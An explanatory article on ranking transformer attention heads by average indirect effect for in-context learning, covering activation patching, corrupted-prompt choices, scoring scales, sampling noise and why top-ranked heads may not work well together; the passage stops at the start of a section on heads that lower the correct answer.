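# Ranking attention heads by average indirect effect, and how well the top-ranked heads work together and on other tasks

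## What the average indirect effect of an attention head is

The average indirect effect (AIE) is a score for attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one word of a text to another. It measures how much a single head raises the probability of the right answer when researchers overwrite that head's output in a run whose prompt contains no usable examples of the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used the score to find the heads through which a model picks up a task from examples. They added the outputs of the highest-scoring heads into one vector, which they named a function vector. The score combines activation patching, an experimental technique, with the statistical definition of an indirect effect from causal mediation analysis.

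### Heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token position starts with a vector that stands for its token, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. For the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, Todd and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

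$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the head output, the vector that head $j$ of that layer adds to the stream. Much of this work uses GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. It has 28 layers of 16 heads each, so 448 head outputs go into the final vector.

In the usual description of a transformer, the layer concatenates the heads' short result vectors and multiplies the combined vector by one large matrix, which obscures this sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits the matrix into one block per head and shows that the product equals a sum with one term per head. A researcher can therefore replace one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in the layer.

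An attention head's output depends on two separable parts of its computation. The attention weights determine how much the head takes from each earlier position, and two other matrices determine what it takes from those positions and what it adds at the destination.

Although the outputs of heads add up, their effects do not necessarily do so. A short technical note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, points out that adding a vector at one layer changes what all the later layers compute in a non-linear way, mostly because of the MLPs and the normalisation steps. Two heads together can therefore change the answer by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

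### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a model to perform a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. If a prompt pairs Italy with Rome, Japan with Tokyo and Kenya with Nairobi, and then ends on France, a capable model continues with Paris, even though the rule isn't written in the prompt. Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40 simple tasks, including this country-to-capital task, and their standard prompt has ten example pairs before the query.

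The AIE concerns in-context learning in the sense of learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) warn in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that the term has a second meaning in the literature. Some earlier work measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that the heads with the most influence on that quantity were not the ones that mattered most for learning from examples.

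To measure what a head contributes, researchers need a prompt on which the ability fails. Todd and colleagues create one by shuffling the example answers, so that Italy might be paired with Nairobi and Japan with Rome. This corrupted prompt keeps the layout and query of the intact one, but its examples no longer match countries with their capitals.

The shuffled prompt still gives some information about the task, because its answers are all capital cities. On six tasks, counting only queries that GPT-J gets right with ten good examples, the model answered 39.1% correctly with shuffled examples and 5.5% with no examples. A head that contributes only the information that the answer should be a city would presumably score low, because the corrupted prompt already provides it.

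### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with a value from another run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten component is related to which landmark the prompt names.

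The choice of prompts determines what such an experiment can find. If the first prompt had been the Colosseum sentence in Italian, patching would have located the components that deal with the language of the text and might have missed those that deal with landmarks. In the country and capital example, the intact prompt and its shuffled version differ in how questions are paired with answers, so patching between them finds heads that are sensitive to the pairing.

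### The indirect effect

Causal mediation analysis asks how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable, the mediator. In the example that Pearl (2001) uses in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a drug gives some patients headaches, these patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the part that runs through aspirin for one patient, we withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken while on it. Write $x^*$ for no drug, $x$ for the drug, $Z$ for aspirin intake, $Y$ for the outcome and $u$ for the patient. The indirect effect is then

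$$Y_{x^*,\,Z_x(u)}(u) - Y_{x^*}(u)$$

To measure the indirect effect, we keep the input at its reference value and give the mediator the value it would have had under the other input. Pearl called this effect "natural". According to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), this was a new label for the "pure" direct and indirect effects that Robins and Greenland had defined in 1992.

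In medicine, the indirect effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. With a neural network, an experimenter can run the same model on the same sentence under any intervention and compare the outputs directly, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose drug works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for this patient. The direct effect (drug, no aspirin) and the indirect effect (aspirin, no drug) are then both zero, yet the treatment cures the patient. Similarly, two heads that work only in combination would each appear to have no effect when tested one at a time.

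### From pronouns to tasks

To study gender bias, Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to attention heads. Their article expands a conference paper of the same year, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. One of their prompts is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the possible continuations. The first fits the stereotype that "she" is the nurse. The other input replaces "she" with "he", and the outcome is the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities.

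For each head, Vig and colleagues kept "she" in the prompt, gave the head the attention weights it would have had with "he", and recorded the proportional change in the ratio. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. These results already rank heads by indirect effect in the textbook sense.

According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Meng and colleagues based their causal tracing method on the method of Vig and colleagues. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the internal states that a model's recall of facts depends on.

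Todd and colleagues then applied the method to in-context learning. They considered only attention heads because these components carry information between positions, and information about the task has to get from the examples to the end of the prompt. Their mediator is the head output, whereas Vig and colleagues used the attention weights. The change makes sense here because, with only its weights restored, a head in a shuffled prompt would attend to the right positions but still take information from mismatched pairs.

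Todd and colleagues first average a head's output at the last token of 100 intact prompts for a task, which gives the head's mean task activation. They then run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace the head's output with this mean, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. This change is the causal indirect effect (CIE), and its average over corrupted prompts and tasks is the AIE.

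In GPT-J, the ten best heads lie mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the end of the prompt they attend mainly to the example answers. Todd and colleagues took this as a sign that the heads carry a description of the task. If they do, adding the sum of their mean outputs for a task (the task's function vector) to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt should make the model perform that task, and to a considerable extent it does. For example, GPT-J normally continues a prompt about what comes to mind when one thinks of the Netherlands with tulips, windmills and cheese, but it continues with Amsterdam when the country-capital function vector is added.

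### A mean in place of the counterfactual value

The CIE differs from Pearl's definition in the value it gives the mediator. Pearl's mediator takes the value it would have had for the same unit, which here is one particular prompt. Following his definition would mean taking the shuffled prompt ending on France, restoring the correct pairing, recording the head's output on the restored prompt, and patching that output in. Todd and colleagues instead patch in the head's mean output over many prompts, most of which end on other countries. Strictly speaking, they measure the effect of setting the head to a fixed value typical of the task, not the part of the prompt's effect that passes through the head.

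The mean suits a search for heads that carry the task, because averaging over many countries removes most of what is specific to one country and leaves what the prompts share. Under the strict definition, a late head whose output on the intact France prompt amounts to the word Paris could score very high, although it carries the answer and its output is little evidence of how the model identified the task. But a ranking based on the mean misses heads whose contribution varies with the query, however important they are for getting the answer right. The mean may also be a vector that the head never produces on any actual prompt.

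Later work still averages the indirect effect but changes other parts of the procedure. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the procedure to relations between objects in images and ranks heads separately for each relation. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses prompts with no examples instead of the shuffled prompts that Todd and colleagues used, and still reports the result as an average indirect effect. When the prompt has no examples, a head can raise its score by supplying the type of answer or the format, which a shuffled prompt already provides. The same head in the same model may therefore score differently in the two set-ups.

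### Restoring and removing

Heimersheim and Nanda call patching "denoising" when it puts activations from an intact run into a corrupted one, and "noising" when it puts corrupted activations into an intact run. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The AIE is a denoising measure, so a high value means that setting the head to its task mean in a corrupted run makes the right answer more likely. The model might still get the answer right without the head.

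Their toy circuit shows how much the results of restoring and removing components can differ. Suppose a later component needs signals from both A and B. Removing either one breaks the circuit, but a restoring score misses both, because restoring one alone does nothing while the other is still corrupted. If a signal from either A or B is enough, restoring either one repairs the output, but a removal test misses both because the remaining one takes over.

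Yin and Steinhardt ranked the attention heads in 12 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, by essentially Todd and colleagues' AIE on 26 tasks. They then disabled the top heads and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks with the prompts intact. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over the whole collection of tasks, which keeps what the head does in general and removes what it does for the task at hand.

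When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the attention heads with the highest average indirect effect (AIE), accuracy fell substantially, and by more than when they disabled induction heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and many researchers had regarded them as the main mechanism of in-context learning. Some heads rank high both by AIE and as induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled only induction heads outside the top 2% by AIE, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as little as when they disabled random heads.

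As a group, the heads that rank high for restoring a task are also heads that the models need, which the definition of the score does not guarantee. But Yin and Steinhardt removed 1% to 20% of a model's heads at a time, so their experiment cannot show whether every removed head was necessary, or whether removing a different set of the same size would have hurt performance more.

### From single heads to a set

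The AIE measures each head separately, but a function vector uses ten or more heads at once, and the best individual heads may not make a good set. Vig and colleagues had already compared the top-ranked heads with sets built by adding one head at a time, based on what each addition contributed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports from removal experiments that in-context learning is a complicated function of which heads are missing, not a sum of their contributions. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching directly for influential subsets of components and reports better results than existing baselines.

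The other question is whether heads chosen on some tasks work on others. Todd and colleagues average the scores for GPT-J over 18 tasks and use the same ten heads for every task, which assumes that mostly the same heads matter for all of them. The average can hide large differences between tasks. A head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.18 on the country-to-capital task and does nothing on the other 17 has an AIE of 0.01, the same as a head that raises it by 0.01 on all 18.

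## Computing the score and ranking the heads

To score the heads on a task, Todd and colleagues use 25 corrupted prompts, in addition to the 100 intact prompts they use to compute the mean task activations. Both kinds of prompt have the letter Q before each input and the letter A before each answer, and they end after the last A, where the model has to produce an answer.

### The steps of the calculation

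Let $p_i^t$ be the $i$-th intact prompt for task $t$. If the correct answer has several tokens, only the first one counts.

Todd and colleagues keep an intact prompt only if the model ranks the correct answer highest. When the model gets a prompt wrong, its heads' outputs may contain little information about the task, and including them would dilute the task information in the mean. They also keep a task only if the model, given ten examples, is more accurate than it would be by always giving the most common answer. Eighteen tasks met this condition for GPT-J, all with answers that do not appear in the prompt (such as translating a word, as opposed to picking the first word of a list).

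In symbols, the mean task activation of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, taken over the $N_t$ intact prompts for the task, is

$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{a_{\ell j}(p_1^t) + a_{\ell j}(p_2^t) + \dots + a_{\ell j}(p_{N_t}^t)}{N_t}$$

Next, they run the model on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ once as it stands, and then once more for each head, with that head's output set to its mean. Let $\pi_0(\tilde p)$ be the probability of the correct answer in the first run, and $\pi_{\ell j}(\tilde p)$ its probability in the run with head $j$ of layer $\ell$ patched. The causal indirect effect is the difference:

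$$\mathrm{CIE}_{\ell j}(\tilde p) = \pi_{\ell j}(\tilde p) - \pi_0(\tilde p)$$

The average indirect effect is a mean over prompts within each task, followed by a mean over tasks. With $T$ tasks, and $n_t$ corrupted prompts $\tilde p_{t,1}, \dots, \tilde p_{t,n_t}$ for task $t$, it is

$$\mathrm{AIE}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\mathrm{CIE}_{\ell j}(\tilde p_{t,i})\right)$$

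Finally, they sort the heads by AIE and keep those at the top. The highest AIE in GPT-J is about 0.053, so patching even the best head alone adds only about five percentage points to the probability of the correct answer. The maximum is about 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. These figures are only roughly comparable because each model has its own list of tasks it can do.

The second term of the CIE is the same for every head, so ranking heads by AIE gives the same order as ranking them by the average probability of the correct answer after patching. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that borrows the method, prints a formula that subtracts the probability on the intact prompt instead of the corrupted one. That may be a slip, and it would make most of the scores negative, but the ranking would not change.

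### How many runs the ranking takes

A single run on an intact prompt yields the outputs of all the heads, so 100 successful runs per task are enough to compute every head's mean output. The corrupted prompts take more compute because each head needs its own run.

With 25 corrupted prompts per task, scoring GPT-J's 448 heads takes 11,200 patched runs per task. The 18 tasks that Todd and colleagues used for GPT-J took 201,600 runs, and 40 tasks would take 448,000. A model with more heads needs more runs, and each run takes more compute in a larger model. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads, and needs 128,000 patched runs per task.

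Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of 12 models on 37 tasks, using 100 prompts per task. The models have 6,608 heads in total, so patching every head on every prompt would take about 24 million runs.

These runs can take much less computation than ordinary ones. The patch affects only the last token, and in a left-to-right model the last position cannot influence earlier ones. A program can therefore store the results for the rest of the prompt and recompute only the last position, starting from the patched layer. The saving is large because a prompt with ten examples has roughly a hundred tokens. Gradient methods, which estimate the scores of all heads together, take even less computation.

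### Averaging over tasks

Pooling the tasks can change which of two heads ranks higher. The following example compares two heads on two tasks, with three corrupted prompts per task.

| | CIEs on task 1 | Mean | CIEs on task 2 | Mean | AIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.15, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.02, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Head B | 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

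Head B outranks head A, although A is 1.5 times as effective as B on task 1. This order is reasonable for choosing one set of heads for both tasks, since A does almost nothing on task 2. It is wrong for choosing a set for task 1 alone, where heads should be ranked by their mean for that task.

The formula gives every task the same weight, however many prompts it has. If task 1 had nine prompts and task 2 had three, and their means stayed the same, averaging over all twelve prompts would give A a score of 0.07 and put it ahead of B. With 25 prompts for every task, both ways of averaging give the same score.

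### The corrupted prompt

A head scores well only if it supplies what the corrupted prompt lacks, so the choice of corrupted prompt affects the ranking. Researchers have used at least four kinds.

#### Shuffled answers

Shuffling the answers can leave some inputs paired with their correct answers. When the answers are all different, a random shuffle leaves one pair correct on average, whatever the number of examples, which is a tenth of the pairs with ten examples and a quarter with four. In a task with two possible answers, such as labelling film reviews positive or negative, about half the examples stay correct if the labels are evenly split, though the pairing is then uninformative overall.

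The experimenter can guard against weak corruptions by checking for them. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which uses abstract patterns in sequences of English words, rejects any corruption that preserves the original pattern. Its corrupted prompts keep the vocabulary, layout, response format and target answer, but randomise the pattern separately in every example and also in the query. Randomising the query makes this a bigger change than shuffling. In a shuffled country-and-capital prompt, the query is still France, so a head that restores the task gives the rest of the model everything it needs to answer Paris. If the query has lost its own pattern, restoring the task may not be enough.

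#### No examples

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* uses prompts without examples and finds high-scoring GPT-J heads from the middle to the late layers, whereas with shuffled answers they are mostly in the early-middle layers. This shift would make sense if the later heads score highly because they supply the format or type of the answer. But the tasks were different as well (antonyms, and finding the negated part of a sentence), which could also explain the shift. Separating the two explanations would require scoring the same heads on the same tasks with both kinds of prompt.

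A prompt without examples is also much shorter. The mean task activation comes from prompts of perhaps a hundred tokens, but the experimenter inserts it into a run with only a few tokens. Part of the head's contribution could be a correction for this difference in length.

#### Unrelated instructions and texts

A prompt can also specify a task by an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with no examples to shuffle. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the score to this case. They asked a large model to write instructions for each task, kept the five that worked best, and computed the mean task activations from 100 prompts that the tested model answered correctly, 20 for each instruction. For the corrupted prompt they replaced the instruction with something uninformative,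 in one of three ways:

- an instruction for another task
- a passage from Wikipedia
- a string of tokens sampled so that the model finds each about as likely as the corresponding token of the instruction

They approximately matched the first two to the real instruction in length and probability. This matters because an ordinary sentence and a string of nonsense could disturb the model in different ways, and a head might then score well for undoing the disturbance.

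Davidson and colleagues tested each of the three replacements with both short and long instructions and found that the top heads hardly differed between the six conditions. They then averaged the scores over all six. At least for instructions, it seems to matter little which uninformative text is used.

The form of the task description matters much more. Davidson and colleagues compared the top 20 heads from instructions with the top 20 from shuffled examples on the same tasks. The two sets shared only 7 heads for the two models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 for the two with 8 billion. Two random sets of 20 out of about a thousand heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap isn't due to chance. The intact prompts changed along with the corrupted ones, and either change could explain why most of the heads differed. In both cases, a head's high AIE depends on how the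 task is presented, so a researcher who wants heads for following instructions shouldn't assume that the heads found with examples will do.

### The number of examples

Ten examples per prompt has become customary. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) adopts the whole procedure, with 100 intact prompts, 25 shuffled prompts and ten examples in each. Ten is a fairly reasonable number because GPT-J's accuracy generally rises with more examples and then levels off on many of the tasks. With ten examples, the model has usually identified the task, and the experimenter discards few prompts because of wrong answers.

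Chung and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on the number of examples by varying it from 4 to 10 and selecting the top 20 heads for each task. They report that a consistent group of important heads appears at every setting. They also compared the function vectors built with adjacent numbers of examples, such as 4 and 5, in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, approached 1 as the number of examples grew.

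This is reassuring about the heads at the top. It is weaker evidence about those near the cut-off, because Chung and colleagues show the agreement in plots and don't report how many of the 20 heads change. The similarity of the vectors doesn't settle this, because if a few heads produce most of the vector, the others could change rank without altering its direction much. The range also doesn't include prompts with fewer than four examples, where shuffling leaves a larger share of the pairs intact and the model is less certain of the task.

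### Probability or logits

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. If $z$ is the logit of the correct answer and $S$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, the probability of the correct answer is

$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + S}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = z - \log S$$

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds. If a head adds 1 to the logit of the correct answer and doesn't change the other logits, the log-odds rise by 1 regardless of their starting value, but the gain in probability depends heavily on the starting probability.

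| Starting probability | Log-odds | Gain from 1 extra logit | Gain from 3 extra logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | −6 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | −2.2 | 0.132 | 0.591 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.453 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.061 | 0.094 |

A head that adds 1 logit to the answer when its probability is 0.5 raises that probability by 0.231. A head that adds 3 logits when the answer's log-odds are −6 raises the probability by only 0.045. The first head's AIE is about five times as high, even though it increases the log-odds by a third as much.

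On a single prompt, probability and log-odds rank the heads identically, because every patched run has the same starting point and a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. The order can change when we average over tasks. Suppose the model's probability on the corrupted prompt is 0.5 for an easier task and 0.0025 for a harder one. Head C adds 1 logit on the easier task and nothing on the harder one, while head D adds 3 logits on the harder task and nothing on the easier one. C ranks higher by AIE (about 0.12 versus 0.02), but D ranks higher by average gain in log-odds (1.5 versus 0.5).

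Tasks can therefore affect the pooled AIE unequally, even though each has the same weight in the average. A task can produce large CIEs if the corrupted prompt leaves the model's probability split between the correct answer and others, but not if it leaves nearly all the probability on a wrong answer. The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the size of the CIEs. GPT-J answers far fewer queries correctly with no examples than with shuffled ones, so its probabilities for the correct answers probably start lower with no examples, and an equally strong push toward those answers usually raises low probabilities less.

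Which scale is better depends on the purpose. When the probability of the right answer rises from 0.0025 to 0.05, the model still gives the same wrong answer, so someone who wants heads that change what the model does may prefer the probability scale, which gives this rise little weight. Someone who wants heads that carry information about the task should give it more weight, because several heads with such effects might together make the model answer correctly. The ranking is meant to pick heads that will act together, so the case for logits seems to me stronger than current practice reflects.

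Many researchers use the difference between the logits of two particular answers. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B short sequences that follow the rule ABA or ABB, with two complete examples and a third to finish. They patched a head's output from a prompt with one rule into a prompt with the other, and measured how much the logit of the answer expected after patching rose relative to the logit of the original answer. Unlike the log-odds, this difference ignores every other token, so it can rank heads differently from the probability even on a single prompt. For example, if a head raises the logits of the right answer and some third word equally, the logit difference increases as much as if only the right answer's logit had risen, but the probability increases less.

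Yang and colleagues also computed the AIE of every head, and the two scores correlated at 0.82. They concluded that both pick out essentially the same heads. The agreement is more striking because the scores differ in more than scale. One uses a single prompt's activation and the opposite rule, while the other uses a mean and shuffled answers. But a correlation over thousands of heads, most of which presumably do very little, depends largely on the few with big effects, so the two scores could still differ considerably in which head they rank tenth and which eleventh.

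### Signed or absolute scores

Todd and colleagues sort heads by signed AIE, so heads that lower the probability of the right answer rank near the bottom. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which tests approximations to patching, instead ranks heads by their absolute scores across prompts. This is useful for finding every head that influences the output, but heads with negative effects can also rank highly, and there is no obvious reason to include them in a function vector.

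Taking absolute values before averaging can also make a head with no effect but erratic results rank too high, because chance variation around zero no longer cancels out. Head A's CIEs on task 2 were −0.02, 0.04 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.01. The mean of their absolute values is 0.023, more than twice as high. Setting negative values to zero before averaging has a similar effect, and gives 0.017 here. Yang and colleagues set negative scores to zero in their plots, which hides the heads with negative scores but does no other harm.

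### Sampling noise near the cut-off

Different prompts would have given every head a slightly different score. This hardly matters for the heads at the very top, but it can change which heads are selected near the cut-off, where the scores are close together.

In the two-task example, head A's pooled AIE of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.024, more than twice the gap between A and B, so three prompts per task are too few. A more realistic case has two heads with true AIEs of 0.010 and 0.008, and a difference between their CIEs that varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.05. These numbers are invented, but plausible given a maximum of 0.053. With 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks, the difference between the two measured scores has a standard error of 0.0024, and the worse head ranks higher about one time in five. With 100 prompts for each of 26 tasks, as in Yin and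 Steinhardt's removal experiments, this happens about one time in fifty. With 25 prompts from a single task, it happens about 42% of the time. Per-task selection avoids the compromises of pooling, but it needs many more prompts for each task to be equally reliable.

To check a ranking for noise, a researcher can resample the prompts, a procedure known as the bootstrap. It needs no further runs of the model if the individual CIEs are still on file:

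1. Put the CIEs in a table with a row for each head and a column for each corrupted prompt.
2. For each task, draw as many columns as it has prompts, at random and with replacement, so that some prompts appear twice and others drop out.
3. Recompute every head's AIE from the drawn columns, sort the heads again, and note the top $k$.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or so, and count how often each head makes the top $k$.

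A head selected in nearly every round has a secure place, while one selected in 55% of rounds owes its place partly to luck. Each round should draw whole columns, the same ones for all heads, because some prompts are easy for every head to improve, which makes the heads' scores rise and fall together. The procedure treats the tasks as fixed, so it doesn't measure how the heads would rank on other tasks. It also treats the mean task activations as fixed, and including the noise in those means requires collecting new intact prompts and patching again.

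Repeating the whole selection with a different random seed is a more complete check, if the seed changes the prompts. One can then compare the selected sets by their Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for heads selected by another method. In its deterministic conditions, all five seeds gave identical sets. In its random condition, the sets listed for three seeds contain eight, seven and six heads. Five heads appear in all three sets, and the least similar pair shares five heads out of nine, an overlap of 0.56.

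The numbers of prompts behind published scores vary considerably.

| Work | Corrupted prompts | Kind of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | 25 per task, 18 tasks for GPT-J | shuffled answers |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 100 per task, 37 tasks | shuffled answers |
| Davidson and colleagues | 25 per task, up to 50 datasets | uninformative text in place of the instruction |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 for each of two rules | shuffled answers |
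| *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* | 200 in all, with a gradient estimate | randomised patterns |

Some related work suggests that far fewer prompts would be enough. *HydraHead* (2026), which scores single heads with a different patching measure, reports a stable ranking from about six samples. *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates how much a correction reduces the error of approximate scores, and this estimate stabilises after 10 to 15 prompts. Neither result applies directly to the AIE. The estimate that stabilises after 10 to 15 prompts is aggregated over many heads, so it stabilises much sooner than the order of two neighbouring heads. A ranking can also look stable as a whole while its tenth and eleventh heads keep swapping places. It is therefore better to measure agreement among the top heads separately, as *When Attribution Patching Lies* does for the top 5, 10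 and 20, alongside a correlation over the full ranking.

Rounding can add to the noise. *HydraHead* warns that bf16, a common 16-bit number format, can give identical scores to heads that differ, whereas the more precise fp16 preserves their order. The AIE is prone to this problem because it is the difference between two probabilities that are often nearly equal. Between 0.5 and 1, bf16 values are about 0.004 apart, which is twice the difference between the two heads in the example above, while fp16 values are about 0.0005 apart. Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces some of the error. Converting the logits to a more precise format before computing the probabilities reduces it further and takes little compute.

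Noise also makes the selected heads' measured AIEs too high on average, because among many heads with similar true effects, those that happened to score well on the sampled prompts rank highest. This bias is largest near the cut-off. Scoring the selected heads again on new corrupted prompts removes it. For ten heads in GPT-J, this takes 250 patched runs per task, compared with 11,200 for the original ranking.

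## Why the highest-ranked heads can fail as a group

Even without sampling noise, the ten heads with the highest AIE may not be the best ten to use together. The AIE is the effect of patching one head alone, but the effect of a function vector also depends on whether its heads duplicate, support or counteract one another.

### The joint effect of a set

The joint effect $v(S)$ of a set of heads $S$ is the rise in the probability of the correct answer when an experimenter patches all of them at once, setting each to its own mean task activation. With $\pi_S(\tilde p)$ for the probability after patching the set, and an average over the same corrupted prompts and tasks as before,

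$$v(S) = \operatorname{mean}_{\tilde p}\big[\pi_S(\tilde p) - \pi_0(\tilde p)\big]$$

For a single head, $v(\{h\})$ is its AIE. For larger sets, the AIE gives no direct information about $v$.

Top-k selection picks the $k$ heads with the highest AIEs, so no other set of $k$ heads has a larger sum of AIEs. If effects are additive, meaning that $v(S)$ equals the sum of the AIEs of the heads in $S$, this set also has the largest joint effect.

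Approximate additivity is enough for a nearly optimal choice. Suppose that for every set of $k$ heads, the sum of the AIEs is within $\varepsilon$ of the joint effect. Write $\Sigma(S)$ for that sum, $T$ for the top-k set and $B$ for the best set. Then

$$v(T) \;\ge\; \Sigma(T) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \Sigma(B) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; v(B) - 2\varepsilon$$

Choosing the top $k$ therefore costs at most $2\varepsilon$. This guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $v(B)$.

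The interaction of two heads measures how far they depart from additivity:

$$I(i,j) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\})$$

A positive interaction means that the heads have a larger effect together than their separate scores indicate, and a negative one means that they have a smaller effect. Three heads can have a large effect together even when all the pairwise interactions between them are zero, for example if a later component needs signals from all three at once.

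There are too many sets of heads to solve this problem by measuring $v$ for each one. GPT-J's 448 heads form 100,128 pairs and about $8 \times 10^{19}$ sets of ten.

### An example with six heads

Take four heads with single effects of 0.20 (A), 0.18 (B), 0.05 (C) and 0.04 (D). Their pairs behave as follows.

| Pair | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.17 |
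| A and C | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| A and D | 0.24 | 0.26 | +0.02 |
| B and C | 0.23 | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| B and D | 0.22 | 0.23 | +0.01 |
| C and D | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.01 |

Top-2 selection picks A and B, whose joint effect is 0.21. Only the pair C and D has a smaller effect. The best pair, A and C, has more than twice the effect of A and B. B has the second-highest individual score, but it adds 0.01 when combined with A. C adds 0.25 to A, five times its individual score.

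Two more heads in the example, E and F, each have an effect of 0 alone but a joint effect of 0.50. They are the best pair, but ranking heads by their single patching effects can't find them, because each has the same score as a head that does nothing. In a large model, hundreds of heads have scores near zero, so the scores give no reason to try this pair. Building a set one head at a time has the same problem when choosing the first head.

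A removal test on intact prompts could find E and F if the model needs both, because removing either one would then lower the probability of the right answer. But a removal test misses heads that can substitute for each other, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, so switching tests would find some missed heads and miss others.

### Duplicate heads

A and B behave like duplicates, heads that supply the same missing information. Suppose a unit in a later MLP detects that the task is about capitals, and its response rises with its input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. Patching A alone supplies 1.0 and restores the full response, while patching B alone supplies 0.9 and restores most of it. Patching both supplies 1.9, but the unit responds as it would to 1.0.

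Top-k selection is prone to picking duplicates because similar heads get similar scores. If a model has ten near-copies of a high-scoring head, they could fill a top-ten list and leave out a head that contributes something different.

Two heads can also duplicate each other's effects without having similar outputs. For example, an early head might help only by changing where a later head attends. In a corrupted run, patching the early head improves the later head's output, so both heads score well. When the experimenter patches both, the later head's output stays at its mean regardless of the early head, so the joint effect is the same as that of the later head alone. The top heads in GPT-J are spread over several layers, so such pairs are possible, and comparing the heads' output vectors wouldn't reveal them.

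### Heads that need each other

A unit with a threshold could explain the joint effect of E and F. Suppose the unit responds only by the amount its input exceeds 1, and each head supplies 0.8. Either head alone then produces no response, while both together supply 1.6 and produce a response of 0.6. In a country-and-capital prompt, for example, one head might supply the relation, another might signal that an answer should come next, and a later component might respond only when it receives both.

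The size of such an interaction depends on how much the corrupted prompt already contributes to the unit. If the prompt contributes 0.5, each head alone produces a response of 0.3 and the two together produce 1.1, so the interaction falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the prompt contributes 1.0, each head produces 0.8 and both produce 1.6, so their effects are additive. Two heads may therefore work only in combination on a prompt without examples, but work separately on a shuffled prompt, which still shows the format and the type of answer.

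C in the example is a milder case. It has some effect on its own, but most of its contribution depends on A or B. A head with a low AIE may therefore do little in any set, like D, or do a lot in the right set.

### Heads that lower the right answer

Some heads make the right answer less likely. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) give a simple model in which such heads exist even at the optimum of training.

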